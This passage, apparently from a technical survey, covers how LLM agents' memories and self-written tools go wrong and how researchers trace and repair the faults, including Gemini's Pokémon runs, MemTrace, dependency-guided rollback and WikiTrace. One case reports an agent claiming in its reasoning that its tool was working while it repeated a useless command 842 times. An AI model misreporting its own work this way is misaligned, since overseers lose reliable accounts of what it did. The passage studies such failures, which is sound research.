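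5. The second instance reads the same context. It may notice that the agent is going in circles, but nothing in the text reveals that the tea doesn't exist.

The second instance was supposed to catch hallucinations, which are false statements a model makes up, but Google reports that it sometimes contributed to the agent's fixations.

Even an agent that reasoned correctly would learn little from a failed search. Suppose it is 95% sure that the tea exists and thinks there are 100 equally likely hiding places. After it has searched 20 of them without success, the probability that the tea exists is

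$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.80}{0.95 \times 0.80 + 0.05} \approx 0.94$$

So 20 failures lower its confidence by only about one percentage point. Bringing the guard an ordinary drink would settle the question, but an agent looking for tea has little reason to try that. The wrong note about CSV files in the first section persisted for the same reason.

The belief is also harder to correct when it appears in several places. If there are five copies and the agent corrects each one with a probability of 90%, it corrects all five only 59% of the time. Gemini may then carry any uncorrected copies into the next summary.

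Poisoned contexts led to strange play. In Google's examples, the agent considered walking in and out of a house in the hope that a guard would move. It also sometimes let its whole team faint on purpose to leave an area, because the game then returns the player to the nearest Pokémon Center, though it also takes half their money.

Google doesn't explain how the agent finally gave up looking for the tea. For the second run, Gemini was prompted to act as a player completely new to the game and to disregard what it knew about events and item locations. Google thinks this worked at least partly, because the agent avoided several false beliefs from other Pokémon games. But it may also have kept the agent from using correct knowledge in a few important places. The instruction addresses false beliefs that come from the model's training, but an agent that misread something during play could still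 copy the mistake into its notes.

Keeping the full history instead of summaries might not have helped. As the context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. Google calls this observation anecdotal, but it resembles the experience-following that Xiong and colleagues measured in other agents.

### Later games, with tools the model wrote

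*Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which Zhang wrote with researchers at Princeton and Google DeepMind, reports that the agent later completed Yellow Legacy on hard mode in August 2025 and Pokémon Crystal in November. From Yellow Legacy onward, the helper agents that people had designed for routes and boulder puzzles were replaced with general commands for editing a notepad, running code, and creating the model's own tools and helper agents. People watching the stream still revised the system prompt and the built-in commands between runs, so the model didn't build the whole scaffold.

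The model wrote its own route planners and a general tool for entering a series of button presses. For a puzzle in Crystal with several switches, it wrote a table in its notepad showing what each combination did. It revised some components, particularly those for navigation and battles, much more than others. Before the final battles in Yellow Legacy, it repeatedly added rules to its battle helper's prompt, then cut them back. It eventually split the work between a main helper and five named checks. The agent reached the last opponent four times and won on the fourth attempt. A single run with no comparison cannot show how much these revisions helped.

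One of the self-written tools failed for 1,003 turns in a row. The agent was trying to reach the Power Plant using Fly, a move that takes the player to towns they have already visited. The Power Plant isn't a town, so Fly can't go there. The agent had also been overshooting its target in a menu. It deleted an older menu tool to make space for a new one, `fly_menu_navigator`, and saved a note that it must use the new tool and "trust its output".

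To run this tool, the agent had to put the word "tool" in its list of buttons to press. It put "Down" there instead, so the scaffold pressed Down and never ran the tool. The agent wrote in its reasoning that the tool was working and had recommended Down. It sent the same command 842 times.

The loop lasted about three and a half hours. The menu has about a dozen destinations, so if every press registered, the cursor cycled through the list dozens of times. During the loop, the agent completed a required self-assessment that included a check for untested assumptions. It wrote that it was mindful of confirmation bias but continued the loop. Eventually it noticed that the cursor had returned to the town where it started, concluded that the Power Plant wasn't on the list, and walked there.

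The agent made two mistakes here, and its note helped hide one of them. If the scaffold had returned an error message whenever it ignored a tool call, it would have been clear on the first turn that the tool wasn't running. Karten and colleagues also found that the agent wrote most new tools within 50 to 200 turns of meeting an obstacle. After about 500 turns without progress, it stopped writing them and repeated itself.

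In one comparison, Gemini 3 Pro was better at abandoning a wrong assumption than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both played Pokémon Crystal with the same scaffold. In a lighthouse with pits in the floor, Gemini 3 Pro at first treated the pits as dangerous, but after running out of safer ideas it stepped into one and found the way forward. Gemini 2.5 Pro got stuck in a loop of bad assumptions and took 16,403 turns to earn the badge. Gemini 3 Pro also reached the early milestones in about half as many turns as the older model.

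### Removing the human from the loop

Karten and colleagues then automated the work people had done between runs. In their system, also called Continual Harness, the model regularly reviews its recent play for signs of failure, such as going in circles or stalling on a goal. It then edits its prompt, helper agents, skills and memory while the game continues.

They compared the self-editing scaffold with a minimal one that had no memory, skills or helper agents, on the part of Pokémon Emerald up to the third gym. Gemini 3 Pro reached 98% of the milestones for $215 with the minimal scaffold, and all of them for $130 with the self-editing one. Flash gained very little from self-editing. Flash-Lite, the weakest model, reached 20% of the milestones with the minimal scaffold but only 3% to 13% when it edited its own scaffold. The self-editing scaffold also closed most of the gap in button presses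 between the minimal scaffold and one written by experts, but it still trailed the expert scaffold, mainly inside gyms and in long battles.

The agents never called most of the skills they wrote and never read most of their memory entries, although every prompt listed the entries' titles. Agents that started with notes from an earlier run consulted them more often than agents consulted notes from their own current run.

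The paper gives conflicting results on whether an agent should keep editing a scaffold it has inherited. In Pokémon Red, agents that did so were more efficient at every milestone than agents that started from scratch, according to the main text. But the appendix describes the agents with inherited scaffolds falling behind even those with the minimal scaffold, after they replaced the inherited helper agents with new ones that hadn't gone through the same repairs.

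### Reminding an assistant of its instructions

Assistants that do office work or programming also depend on summaries in long sessions. A user may tell an agent early on to wait for approval before deleting anything. If compaction drops that instruction, the agent continues without it. An instruction can also remain in the context but stop affecting what the agent does. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this behavioral state decay in *Remember When It Matters*. For example, an agent may identify a requirement at the start of a task and later violate it while fixing an unrelated bug, or it may retry a command that has already failed.

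Wu and colleagues at Meta AI add a second model that monitors the acting agent and can send it reminders. This memory agent runs at the first step and then at fixed intervals. Each time, it receives the task description, the most recent steps and its stored notes.

First it updates the notes by saving or deleting single entries. The notes contain facts about the task, records of what the agent has tried, and an assessment of progress that the acting agent never sees. Then it uses the updated notes to decide whether to send a short reminder. The scaffold adds the reminder only to the acting agent's next call.

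The memory agent receives the task description every time, so the original instructions don't depend on being kept in a summary. An instruction that the user gives later can be lost if the memory agent doesn't save it before it drops out of the recent steps.

Wu and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 as the memory agent and tested the system with two acting agents. Terminal-Bench 2.0 consists of command-line tasks, and τ²-Bench simulates customer service. The table gives the share of tasks solved on the first attempt.

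| Acting agent | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.6% → 45.9% | 55.0% → 61.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | gain of 2.4 points | gain of 2.5 points |

Sonnet may have gained more partly because a stronger model reviewed its work. When Opus reminded another instance of Opus, the gain on Terminal-Bench amounted to about two tasks, which is weak evidence by itself.

The gains also varied by type of task. Sonnet's τ²-Bench scores rose by about 10 points on airline and retail tasks but only 3 on telecom, according to The Decoder's *Meta AI uses a second AI agent as a memory coach*. In one airline task, a customer claimed Gold status, but the airline's records listed him as a regular customer. Without the memory agent, the acting agent believed him and granted compensation. When the memory agent was added, it reminded the acting agent to rely on the verified records.

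Giving the acting agent all the notes at every step worked less well than selective reminders. A version that had to send a reminder every time was competitive, but its gains varied more between types of task. The second model's general advice, given without keeping any notes, helped in some areas and hurt in others. These comparisons suggest that both the stored notes and the choice of when to use them matter.

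When the smaller model Qwen3.5-27B served as the memory agent, it lowered the acting agent's performance until the researchers trained it for this role. The Decoder reports that even in the full system, most of the remaining errors came from poor judgement about the notes rather than from forgetting. The memory agent was sometimes too confident in speculative inferences. A reminder based on such a guess could mislead the acting agent much as the goal of finding tea misled Gemini.

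## MemTrace: finding the memory operation that caused a failure

An assistant that has kept notes on a user for months can give a wrong answer because of something it wrote in one of their earliest conversations. It may have rewritten that note several times since, so a developer investigating the failure finds a wrong answer, the latest version of the note and a very long log. *MemTrace* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for finding the step that caused the failure.

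An ordinary log lists operations in the order they happened. It might show that the system updated an entry in March and answered a question in June, but not that the answer depended on the update. The logs in this study could reach tens of megabytes. Every memory system tested produced logs of more than a million tokens, and the more advanced systems' logs approached ten million.

Removing a suspect entry and rerunning the task works for an agent that retrieves a few old runs, but it is impractical here. To test one early entry, a developer would have to repeat every later update, possibly hundreds of them, and do so again for each other suspect. A later step might also fail in the rerun, so even the right correction could seem not to work.

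### A graph of what depended on what

Developers first add tracing statements to the memory system's source code. As the system runs, these statements record each operation with its inputs and outputs, and the records form a graph. Some nodes are variables, which are pieces of data such as a message, a stored memory, a prompt or an answer. The others are operations, such as extracting a fact, updating a memory or searching the store. Arrows lead from inputs to the operation that uses them, and from the operation to its outputs. If the system overwrites a memory, the graph keeps the old and new versions as separate nodes. The graphs averaged about 2,260 nodes and 3,610 arrows.

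The aim is to find what Deng and colleagues call the earliest decisive faulty operation. Let $Z(\mathcal{G}) = 1$ if the run recorded in the graph $\mathcal{G}$ ended in a wrong answer, and 0 if the answer was right. Let $\mathcal{G}^{(o,*)}$ be an imagined version of the run in which operation $o$ gives the correct output and every operation downstream of it works perfectly. The set of decisive faults is

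$$\mathcal{D}(\mathcal{G}) = \{\, o : o \text{ is faulty, everything upstream of } o \text{ is correct, and } Z(\mathcal{G}^{(o,*)}) = 0 \,\}$$

and the operation to blame is the one that happened first:

$$o^* = \arg\min_{o \in \mathcal{D}(\mathcal{G})} t_o$$

where $t_o$ is the time of operation $o$. In words, it is the earliest step that went wrong although everything leading up to it was right, and whose correction would have produced the right answer if nothing had gone wrong afterwards.

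Suppose an assistant helps a user book flights:

1. In January, the user mentions always taking an aisle seat. Operation $o_1$ stores "Prefers aisle seats."
2. In March, the user mentions that their sister likes the window. Operation $o_2$ changes the entry to "Prefers window seats."
3. In June, the user asks which seat they usually take. Operation $o_3$ retrieves the entry.
4. Operation $o_4$ answers "A window seat."

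The fault is in $o_2$, because it received the correct preference but didn't preserve it. The only relevant upstream operation, $o_1$, was correct. The fault in $o_2$ is also decisive, because if $o_2$ had kept the user's preference, a working search and a working answer would have given "an aisle seat". A developer who read only the June part of the log would see a search that found the relevant entry and an answer that agreed with it.

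Mem0, a widely used memory system, made a similar mistake in the study. It had stored that a user bought a new tennis racket at a sports store downtown. An update replaced this with a note that the user was working on their tennis with a new racket, so the system could no longer answer a question about where the racket came from. Another update merged two visits to car shows into one.

Taken literally, the definition lets a harmless mistake count as the cause of the failure. Suppose $o_1$ had misspelled the user's name and the only mistake that mattered was in $o_4$. Correcting the spelling and letting everything downstream work perfectly would produce the right answer, because "everything downstream" includes $o_4$. An operation therefore has to count as faulty only if it mishandles something the question depends on. *MemDoctor* (Jiang, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a later study of assistants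 that remember both text and images, makes this explicit by defining a stage as faulty if its input contains a fact needed for the answer and its output does not.

### Following a fact through the graph

MemTrace has a language model search the graph as follows:

1. A search program looks through the original messages, using the question and the correct answer together as its query. The eight best matches and the question go on a list of things to explore, which can hold up to 16 items.
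2. The model takes the earliest item on the list and inspects the operations that produced or used it.
3. If an operation worked correctly, the model adds the outputs that carry the relevant information to the list.
4. This continues until the model finds the decisive fault or reaches 200 steps.

In the flight example, the model would start from the January message, find that $o_1$ stored it correctly, follow the entry to $o_2$ and stop there.

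The MemTrace-OBS variant drops the arrows and turns the operations back into a log, which the model searches by keyword, as a coding agent searches a large codebase. This takes less compute, but the model tends to search for words from the correct answer and go straight to the last steps before the wrong answer.

### Results on 160 failures

Deng and colleagues ran four memory systems on long conversations from three public datasets. The simplest, long-context memory, keeps the conversation in a context of 32,000 tokens. The retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system stores the conversation in unaltered chunks and searches them for each question. Mem0 extracts short facts from messages and can later update or delete them. EverMemOS also extracts memories, and during retrieval a model checks whether the results are sufficient and can write new queries. All four ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small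 model from 2025.

The systems produced 1,514 errors. Members of the research team reviewed these until they had 40 genuine faults for each system, with three people labelling each case. In 70 of the 230 cases reviewed (30%), the memory system wasn't to blame. The dataset's reference answer was wrong or lacked support in 67 of these, and the automatic grader had rejected an acceptable answer in the other three. For example, one reference answer gave six basketball wins where the cited messages mentioned five. It therefore makes sense to check the answer key before debugging the memory.

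The team sorted the genuine faults by type.

| Error type | What happened to the information |
|---|---|
| Extraction | The system never stored it |
| Update | The system stored it, then removed or damaged it in a rewrite |
| Deletion | The system stored it, then deleted the entry |
| Retrieval | It was in the store, but the search didn't return it |
| Response | It was in the context, but the model still answered wrongly |

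They found no deletion errors. Only Mem0 deletes memories, and deletions made up about 1% of its changes.

The next table gives the percentage of cases in which GPT-5.4 named the faulty operation, along with the average cost per case. In the comparison method, the model read the log all at once.

| Memory system | Log all at once | MemTrace | MemTrace-OBS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-context | 0.0 | 20.0 | 7.5 |
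| RAG | 52.5 | 65.8 | 87.5 |
| Mem0 | 5.0 | 59.2 | 55.0 |
| EverMemOS | 17.5 | 7.5 | 35.0 |
| All | 18.8 | 38.1 | 46.3 |
| Tokens per case | 1.17 million | 1.88 million | 0.30 million |
| Minutes per case | 0.9 | 4.1 | 1.0 |

The searchable log had the best overall result, 46%, but RAG raises this figure a good deal. RAG stores the conversation unchanged, so the fault can only lie in the search or in the answer, and a guess has a fair chance of being right. On the other three systems, MemTrace-OBS averaged 32.5%, MemTrace 28.9% and the all-at-once method 7.5%. Following the arrows helped most with long-context memory. It also did slightly better on Mem0, but by less than two cases out of 40. These are the two systems whose faults more often arose while they were building or updating the memory.

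The comparison with reading the log at once is somewhat unfair. The logs were too long, so this method kept only the latest 600,000 tokens, which could leave out an early fault. The tracing methods also lost most of their advantage when the task was only to name the type of error. GPT-5.4 got this right in 52% to 54% of cases with all three methods. With GPT-4.1 mini doing the tracing, no method named the faulty operation in more than 15% of cases.

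The labels are uncertain. Before discussing the cases, annotators disagreed on 3% to 46% of them, depending on the pair. The annotation software also showed annotators an automatic guess at the faulty operation, which may have influenced their labels.

Finding the cause of a failure is hard even when the agent has no long-term memory. In *CUADebug*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 204 failed runs in which an agent operated a computer by mouse and keyboard. Two annotators independently chose the same step as the cause in 86% of cases. The automatic debugger found that step in 20% to 47% of cases, depending on the models used.

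### Using the diagnoses to improve prompts

Diagnoses can be useful together even if many of them are wrong, because many failures share a cause. Deng and colleagues had GPT-5.4 summarize MemTrace's findings on Mem0. One recurring problem was that Mem0's instructions limited it to storing facts from the user's messages. When the assistant recommended a list of music venues, Mem0 stored nothing, so the assistant couldn't repeat the list later.

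The researchers then used the diagnoses to revise Mem0's prompts for extracting facts, updating memories and answering questions. In each of three rounds, Mem0 processed a new conversation, MemTrace diagnosed the wrong answers, and GPT-5.4 rewrote only the prompts used in the faulty operations. On seven other conversations, Mem0's score rose from 59.08% to 66.70%. Tracing took about 490,000 tokens and 1.3 minutes per failed case.

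Without the diagnoses, the same procedure lowered the score to 44.73%. This comparison was harsh, because GPT-5.4 was given only the answering step but had to rewrite all three prompts, so it had no information about how two of them had performed. The result is good evidence that rewriting prompts without such information does harm, but weaker evidence that MemTrace is needed, since a developer who read a few failures might also have noticed the rule about user messages.

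In this experiment, MemTrace also received a description of how Mem0 works and the exact messages that contained the answer. Such help raised its accuracy from 44% to 58% on the 120 benchmark cases that don't involve long-context memory.

### Diagnosis without the correct answer

Even in its standard form, MemTrace receives the correct answer to the question, which is normally unavailable when real users ask questions. Deng and colleagues tested how much this matters for the initial search. The top eight results included 70% of the messages that held the evidence when the query contained the correct answer, 62% when it contained the question and the system's own wrong answer, and 60% when it contained the question alone. They didn't run the rest of the method without the correct answer. Its performance would probably drop more, because the model also uses that answer to judge whether an operation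 lost something important.

The method assumes one decisive fault. If a question requires facts from two users' separate memory stores and the system has damaged both, correcting only one wouldn't fix the answer, so neither fault counts as decisive. Deng and colleagues extend the definition to the smallest set of faults that must be corrected together to fix the answer, but they haven't built a search for it. Developers also need access to the source code. They choose which steps to record, and a fault in an unrecorded step won't appear in the graph.

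Jiang and colleagues designed MemDoctor to diagnose memory failures without using the correct answer. The model that built the memory also checks it, working backward from its own answer. It first lists the facts that the question requires. It looks for each fact in the retrieved records, then in the rest of the store, then in older versions of records. If the fact is in none of these, the model attributes the failure to the original writing step. The system accepts a diagnosis only if the evidence is in the place the model identifies.

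This works for missing facts, but a wrong fact can pass every check. In 133 cases, the researchers replaced correct values with plausible wrong ones. The model then answered incorrectly 45% of the time, compared with 2% when they only reordered the sentences in the same records. In 97% of those wrong answers, it quoted the false record as evidence. When asked to diagnose such failures without being told that the answer was wrong, it found no problem in two-thirds of them.

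The wrong values raised the failure rate by 68 points when nothing else in memory supported the right answer, but by only 10 points when another record or a stored image did.

Telling the model that an answer was wrong also helped. With that information and up to five attempts, it identified the faulty stage in 67% of 247 failures that the researchers deliberately caused. This task was easier than MemTrace's because the model had to choose among four stages instead of thousands of operations.

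### How often the memory is at fault

A wrong answer from an agent with a memory isn't necessarily a memory failure. In *D²ACCI*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,140 wrong answers from their own memory system on PersonaMem-V2, a multiple-choice benchmark about preferences that users imply but don't state. Jiang and colleagues did a similar analysis of 467 failures on questions about conversations with text and photos, and could trace 394 of them to a stage.

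| Where the failure arose | D²ACCI | MemDoctor |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the memory | 0.1% | 18% |
| Updating it | no separate category | 10% |
| Retrieving it | 13.0% | 34% |
| Applying constraints | 29.8% | no separate category |
| Producing the answer | 57.1% | 38% |

In the D²ACCI analysis, 87% of failures arose after retrieval, and Liu and colleagues conclude that better storage and search would have helped little. Some of these failures still involved the memory software, because "constraints" include removing memories that the user asked the assistant to forget or has since revised, which is also that software's job. Counting these, about 43% of all failures involved memory.

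The two studies' results probably differ partly because of their test questions. An agent that has to infer a preference from hints can choose the wrong option even when it has all the right memories. The studies also used different methods. Jiang and colleagues replaced the output of each stage with a correct one and checked whether the answer became right, whereas Liu and colleagues applied fixed rules to the logs. If such rules only check that a relevant memory reached the context, they will classify the failure as an answering error even when the memory was false.

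The D²ACCI system did make serious errors when writing memories on another benchmark. It merged three entries about a man's dogs into "James has dogs", so it couldn't name the breed of the second dog. Making the system merge entries less readily recovered 4.48 points. The same system can therefore need better memory writing for one kind of question and better answering for another.

Finding the operation that caused a failure requires records of the intermediate steps. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o assign causes to 60 cases and compared its labels with a person's. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.57 when GPT-4o had the full traces and 0.26 when it had only the answers and scores. Kappa between two people was 0.67. Without the traces, GPT-4o couldn't assign a cause in 36 of the 60 cases.

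Developers who can't trace every operation can still narrow down the cause with two reruns. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) does this for 722 cases in which an assistant using Mem0 could state a user's preference when asked but failed to act on it. The first rerun gives the assistant the relevant part of the original conversation. If it succeeds, retrieval was at fault. If it fails, the second rerun gives it the preference as a plain statement. Success then means it had failed to understand the conversation, while failure means it can't apply even a plainly stated preference.

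### Failures caused by skills and tools

The systems in MemTrace's benchmark mostly store facts from conversations, which are fairly easy to check against the original messages. Lessons are harder to check because a lesson can fit all its evidence and still be wrong, like the note about CSV files in the first section. It is also harder to trace a failure to a lesson, because the agent may not have followed it.

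Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, traced failures to skills by comparing runs of the same task. If the agent failed with a skill but passed without it or with a similar one, they examined both runs for the cause. They used Claude Opus 4.6 and confirmed 125 failures, plus 182 cases in which the agent passed but the skill more than doubled the time or tokens needed.

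Only two of the 125 failures arose because the skill's description misled the agent about when to use it. In 86, a relevant skill led the agent to get part of the task wrong or leave it out. For instance, an agent calculating net exports as a percentage of GDP left out the multiplication by 100 when it used one skill, but got the right values with another.

As with memory entries, a single rerun can mislead. An agent that passes 80% of the time with or without a skill will fail with it and pass without it in $0.2 \times 0.8 = 16\%$ of paired runs. Manual review and the removal of duplicates cut 315 candidate failures to 125. The researchers' automatic tool, SkillTriage, agreed with their detailed labels for 89% of the failures and 73% of the slowdowns, but it only classifies cases that people have already confirmed. Most of the skills came from the benchmarks or public collections, not from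 the agent.

*SkillSmith* (2026) deals with skills and tools that an agent keeps revising. It ranks them with a formula from ordinary software debugging. If a component $o$ was active in $n_f$ failed runs and $n_p$ successful ones, and there were $N_f$ failures in total, its suspiciousness is

$$\text{susp}(o) = \frac{n_f}{\sqrt{N_f\,(n_f + n_p)}}$$

Suppose there were 10 failures. A date parser that was active in eight of them and in two successes scores $8/\sqrt{10 \times 10} = 0.8$. A file reader that was active in all 10 failures but also in 40 successes scores $10/\sqrt{10 \times 50} \approx 0.45$. The parser ranks higher as a possible cause, although the file reader was active in more failures.

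A working tool that the agent uses only on hard tasks will also score high, so the system tests the highest-scoring components by checking what happens when they change. It distinguishes faults in a tool, faults in a skill, and failures that occur only when two skills are active together. It also looks for a single component that causes several skills to fail. If no component stands out, the model reads the full trajectories instead.

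*AECG* (2026) uses two independent model judges that must connect a specific clause in the skill to something the agent did that contributed to the failure. They must also consider other explanations, such as the agent not following the skill, and can decline to blame any skill.

Careful diagnosis can also improve what an agent writes next. *DeFA* (2026) builds a graph of how events in a failed run depended on each other and uses it to find the decisive error. Using these diagnoses to revise an agent's skills gave results 6 to 15 percentage points better than Trace2Skill, an existing method that turns lessons from trajectories into skills.

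## Rollback and evidence links: repairing an agent's memory

After someone finds a bad entry in an agent's memory, by hand or with a tracing method such as MemTrace, deleting it is often not enough. The agent may already have acted on it or used it to write other entries.

Suppose a shop's support assistant has stored a wrong note: "Customers can return home goods within 45 days." The correct limit is 30 days.

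| Item | Where it came from | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The note itself | A misread conversation | Correct it to 30 days |
| Lesson A: "Tell lamp buyers they have 45 days" | The note alone | Withdraw it and write a new one from the corrected note |
| Lesson B: "Refund home goods to the original card" | A summary that included the note, and the shop's returns page | Keep it, because the returns page supports it |
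| A refund for a lamp bought 40 days earlier | The note | Report it to a person |

Repairing the memory does not recover the refunded money. A person has to decide whether the shop should ask the customer to return it or accept the loss. The refund also leaves a trajectory in which the agent approved a return on day 40 and met no problems. A later update could infer the wrong rule from it again, so the repair has to mark that trajectory as well.

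### Following dependencies forward

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, automate much of this in a method called dependency-guided rollback. The agent's software has to record which earlier items went into each memory, claim, plan, tool call and answer. Given a failed run and a list of faulty memories, the method works as follows:

1. It builds a graph of these records, with arrows from each item to whatever used it.
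2. It follows the arrows forward from each faulty memory, or from the step that wrote it. A step that merely happened later doesn't count as affected.
3. It checks whether each affected item also has support from a source outside the affected part of the graph.
4. It deletes the faulty memories, marks unsupported steps as invalid, and can quarantine unsupported derived memories, which keeps them for auditing but hides them from the agent.
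5. It replays the invalid steps that could influence the final answer, along with any invalid steps they need, and writes a new answer.

If $F$ is the set of faulty memories and $P$ is the set of affected items with other support, the items that need repair are

$$A = \left(\bigcup_{m \in F} \text{Reach}(m)\right) \setminus P$$

where $\text{Reach}(m)$ is everything the arrows lead to from $m$. In the shop example, both lessons and the refund are reachable from the note, and lesson B is in $P$.

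One test case shows why replay matters. A corrupted memory gave StoreC's price for a product as $88.67 instead of $63.99, so StoreB seemed cheapest at $66.95. The rollback method deleted the memory and reran the price comparison, which gave the right answer. All the other methods failed this case, including one that deleted the corrupted memory.

The support check is lenient, because a single unaffected source is enough to keep an item, even if it supports only part of it. Lesson A would survive if it also cited the returns page for the fact that lamps are home goods. The quarantine rule also has a gap. It applies only if a derived memory repeats a specific detail from the fault, such as a number or a date, that appears in no clean memory, so "Lamp buyers have plenty of time" would remain active.

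### Repairs that don't last

Wang and colleagues tested the method on 150 cases in shopping, travel and customer support. They planted four kinds of fault: corrupted values, outdated records left by a failed update, records about another user, and summaries that had changed a fact. They told each repair method which memories were faulty, so the experiment measures repair and not detection.

The table gives results with GPT-4o. The recurrence column lists the share of corrected cases that failed again when a fresh agent received the same request and the repaired memory.

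| Method | Answer corrected | Recurrence | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty the whole memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 4.0 |
| Delete the memories retrieved in the affected part of the run | 34.0% | 43.1% | 4.1 |
| Have a language model plan the repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 9.8 |
| Dependency-guided rollback | 85.3% | 26.6% | 5.7 |
| Rollback that replays nearly every step | 84.0% | 7.1% | 24.0 |

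Rollback corrected the most answers and kept every sound memory, but many of its repairs didn't last. The share of all cases that it corrected and that stayed correct is about

$$0.853 \times (1 - 0.266) \approx 63\%$$

The same calculation gives 68% for the repairs planned by a language model and 78% for the version that replays nearly everything. Selective replay therefore uses much less computation, but its repairs are less durable.

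Outdated records caused most of the difficulty. Rollback corrected 94.1% of these cases, but 78.1% of the corrected ones failed again. A failed update leaves the old value in the store and the new one missing, so a lasting repair has to delete the old value and restore the new one.

Rollback's repairs lasted better with newer models. On Gemini-3.6-Flash, rollback corrected 73.3% of cases and model-planned repairs corrected 74.0%, a difference of one case. Their shares of lasting corrections were also about equal, but rollback needed 5.5 model calls instead of 8.4. On Qwen3.6-27B, rollback corrected 66.0% of cases, compared with 61.3% for model-planned repairs, and had much lower recurrence. Each configuration ran only once.

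The benchmark barely tested whether the method can clean up derived memories. The method considered 143 of them, kept 141 because they had other support, and quarantined none, possibly in part because its support check is lenient. The results are good evidence for deleting known faults and redoing the affected steps, but they provide little evidence about whether the method can find a contaminated lesson.

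A second test used 50 cases adapted from an existing benchmark, most of them with two to four corrupted memories. Rollback corrected 68.0% of the cases, compared with 54.0% for the next best method. In one case, three memories (a record of a web page, a fact drawn from it, and a short answer) contained the same wrong label for a button. The language model's repair plan deleted all three, but the agent still produced the wrong label. Rollback also looked up the page again and found the right label.

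### Withdrawing first and rebuilding later

*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) focuses on derived memories. Its system first withdraws everything derived from the bad entry, so that the agent can't use any of it during the repair, and then builds replacements from the remaining evidence. The agent can use a replacement only if it passes a set of checks and the system has also repaired any affected items it depends on. This is safer than accepting any single source as support, but in the shop example the agent would lose lesson B, which is sound, until the system had rebuilt it from the returns page.

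Some replacements cost more than they are worth, so MemoRepair chooses the set $S$ that maximizes

$$\sum_{i \in S} (w_i - \lambda c_i)$$

where $w_i$ is the value of replacement $i$, $c_i$ is its cost, and $\lambda$ sets how much cost matters. If an item is in $S$, everything it requires must be in $S$ too. Suppose a summary has a net value of −2, and two skills that require it have net values of 3 each. Repairing the summary alone would be a waste, but repairing all three yields 4. A standard graph algorithm finds the best set exactly.

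On two benchmarks, six existing memory systems, including Mem0, left 69.8% to 94.3% of the affected items available to the agent. MemoRepair left none, which follows from its design if the dependency records are complete. It produced over 90% as many valid replacements as a method that attempted every repair, using 57% to 76% of the resources.

Most withdrawn items were not replaced, however. On ToolBench, a set of tasks that use APIs, MemoRepair replaced 45.1% of the potentially repairable items after a correction and 22.4% after a deletion. On MemoryArena, a test of memory over long tasks, it replaced only 5.1% after a deletion, largely because the other items couldn't be rebuilt without the deleted source. The paper's task score comes from a formula that counts missing and outdated memories, so it isn't direct evidence that agents complete more tasks after a repair.

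### Influence that nobody recorded

Both methods can find an affected item only if the records link it to the fault. When Zhao and colleagues removed 1% of these links, 17.7% of the affected items stayed available to the agent.

Long chains of dependencies would explain why such a small gap matters so much. If an item depends on the bad entry through $k$ links in a row, and each link is missing with probability $p$, the search misses the item with probability

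$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

With $k = 19$, this comes close to all four reported results.

| Links removed | Items still available | Formula with $k = 19$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.6% | 9.1% |
| 1% | 17.7% | 17.4% |
| 2% | 34.2% | 31.9% |
| 5% | 61.8% | 62.3% |

The value 19 is fitted to the results, and real dependency graphs have branches, so it doesn't measure their depth. It does suggest that an agent that builds new lessons on earlier ones needs nearly perfect records.

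Records may miss some of a memory's influence. In MEMDRIFT, a remark about skimming novels affected how an agent set up a work tool. A log of only the memories that an agent cites as reasons will miss an effect like this. Logging everything in the context would include the remark, but also link it to many steps it didn't affect.

### Lessons linked to their evidence

*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes WikiTrace, a system that gives an agent a way to recognize a bad lesson before acting on it, whereas rollback begins after someone has identified a bad memory. WikiTrace links each lesson to the complete trajectory of the original run and to a summary of why that run succeeded or failed. The agent receives all the lessons at the start of a task. Its instructions are to open the evidence whenever an action fails, or when a lesson lacks a necessary detail,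 conflicts with another lesson or comes from a failed run.

For example, two lessons for a Minecraft crafting task conflicted. One recommended a procedure, and the other wrongly ruled it out because of a failed run. An agent that had only the lessons followed the wrong one and failed. With WikiTrace, the agent opened the record of the successful run, saw that the procedure had worked, and completed the task.

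To find out how memory does harm, Lee and colleagues collected 355 failures from five memory methods, including WikiTrace, on tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts without memory. GPT-5.6 Sol compared each failed run with a run without memory and assigned a cause.

| Cause | Failures |
|---|---|
| The agent followed a wrong memory item | 70 |
| It applied a valid item where it didn't belong | 41 |
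| It misused a valid item | 45 |
| It followed one item and overlooked a better one | 28 |
| No link to memory found | 171 |

The first four rows add up to 184 failures, or 52%. The original trajectory would be most useful for the first two, which account for 31%. These labels depend on the agent's written reasoning, so they may miss a memory that influenced the agent but wasn't mentioned in that reasoning.

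The main experiments ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash on eight sets of tasks. The average score was 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with WikiTrace. The lessons therefore account for 7.5 points of the 10.7-point gain, and the links for 3.2. Averages varied by about two points between trials, so the size of the links' gain is uncertain, but WikiTrace scored highest on all eight sets. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the links added 1.8 points on three sets.

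The links also reduced the share of previously solved tasks that the agent failed, from 6.5% with the lessons alone to 4.5%. Memory did not cause all of these failures. When the researchers reran the agent without memory, it failed 9.7% of the tasks it had usually solved before.

It is unclear how much of the benefit came from reading the evidence. In simulated text worlds, the agent opened a source in 22% of runs on easy tasks and 44% on hard ones. Even when it opened nothing, it scored higher than the agent with only the lessons, and it reported using fewer lessons. The instruction to check lessons, which the comparison agent didn't have, may have made it more selective. The links themselves have stronger support from runs where a failed action prompted the agent to look up a specific fact. WikiTrace led by 17.3 points in those runs.

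WikiTrace cost 1.17 times as much per task as using the lessons alone. It never corrects or deletes a lesson, so another agent may have to rediscover the same error.

### Faults over a long deployment

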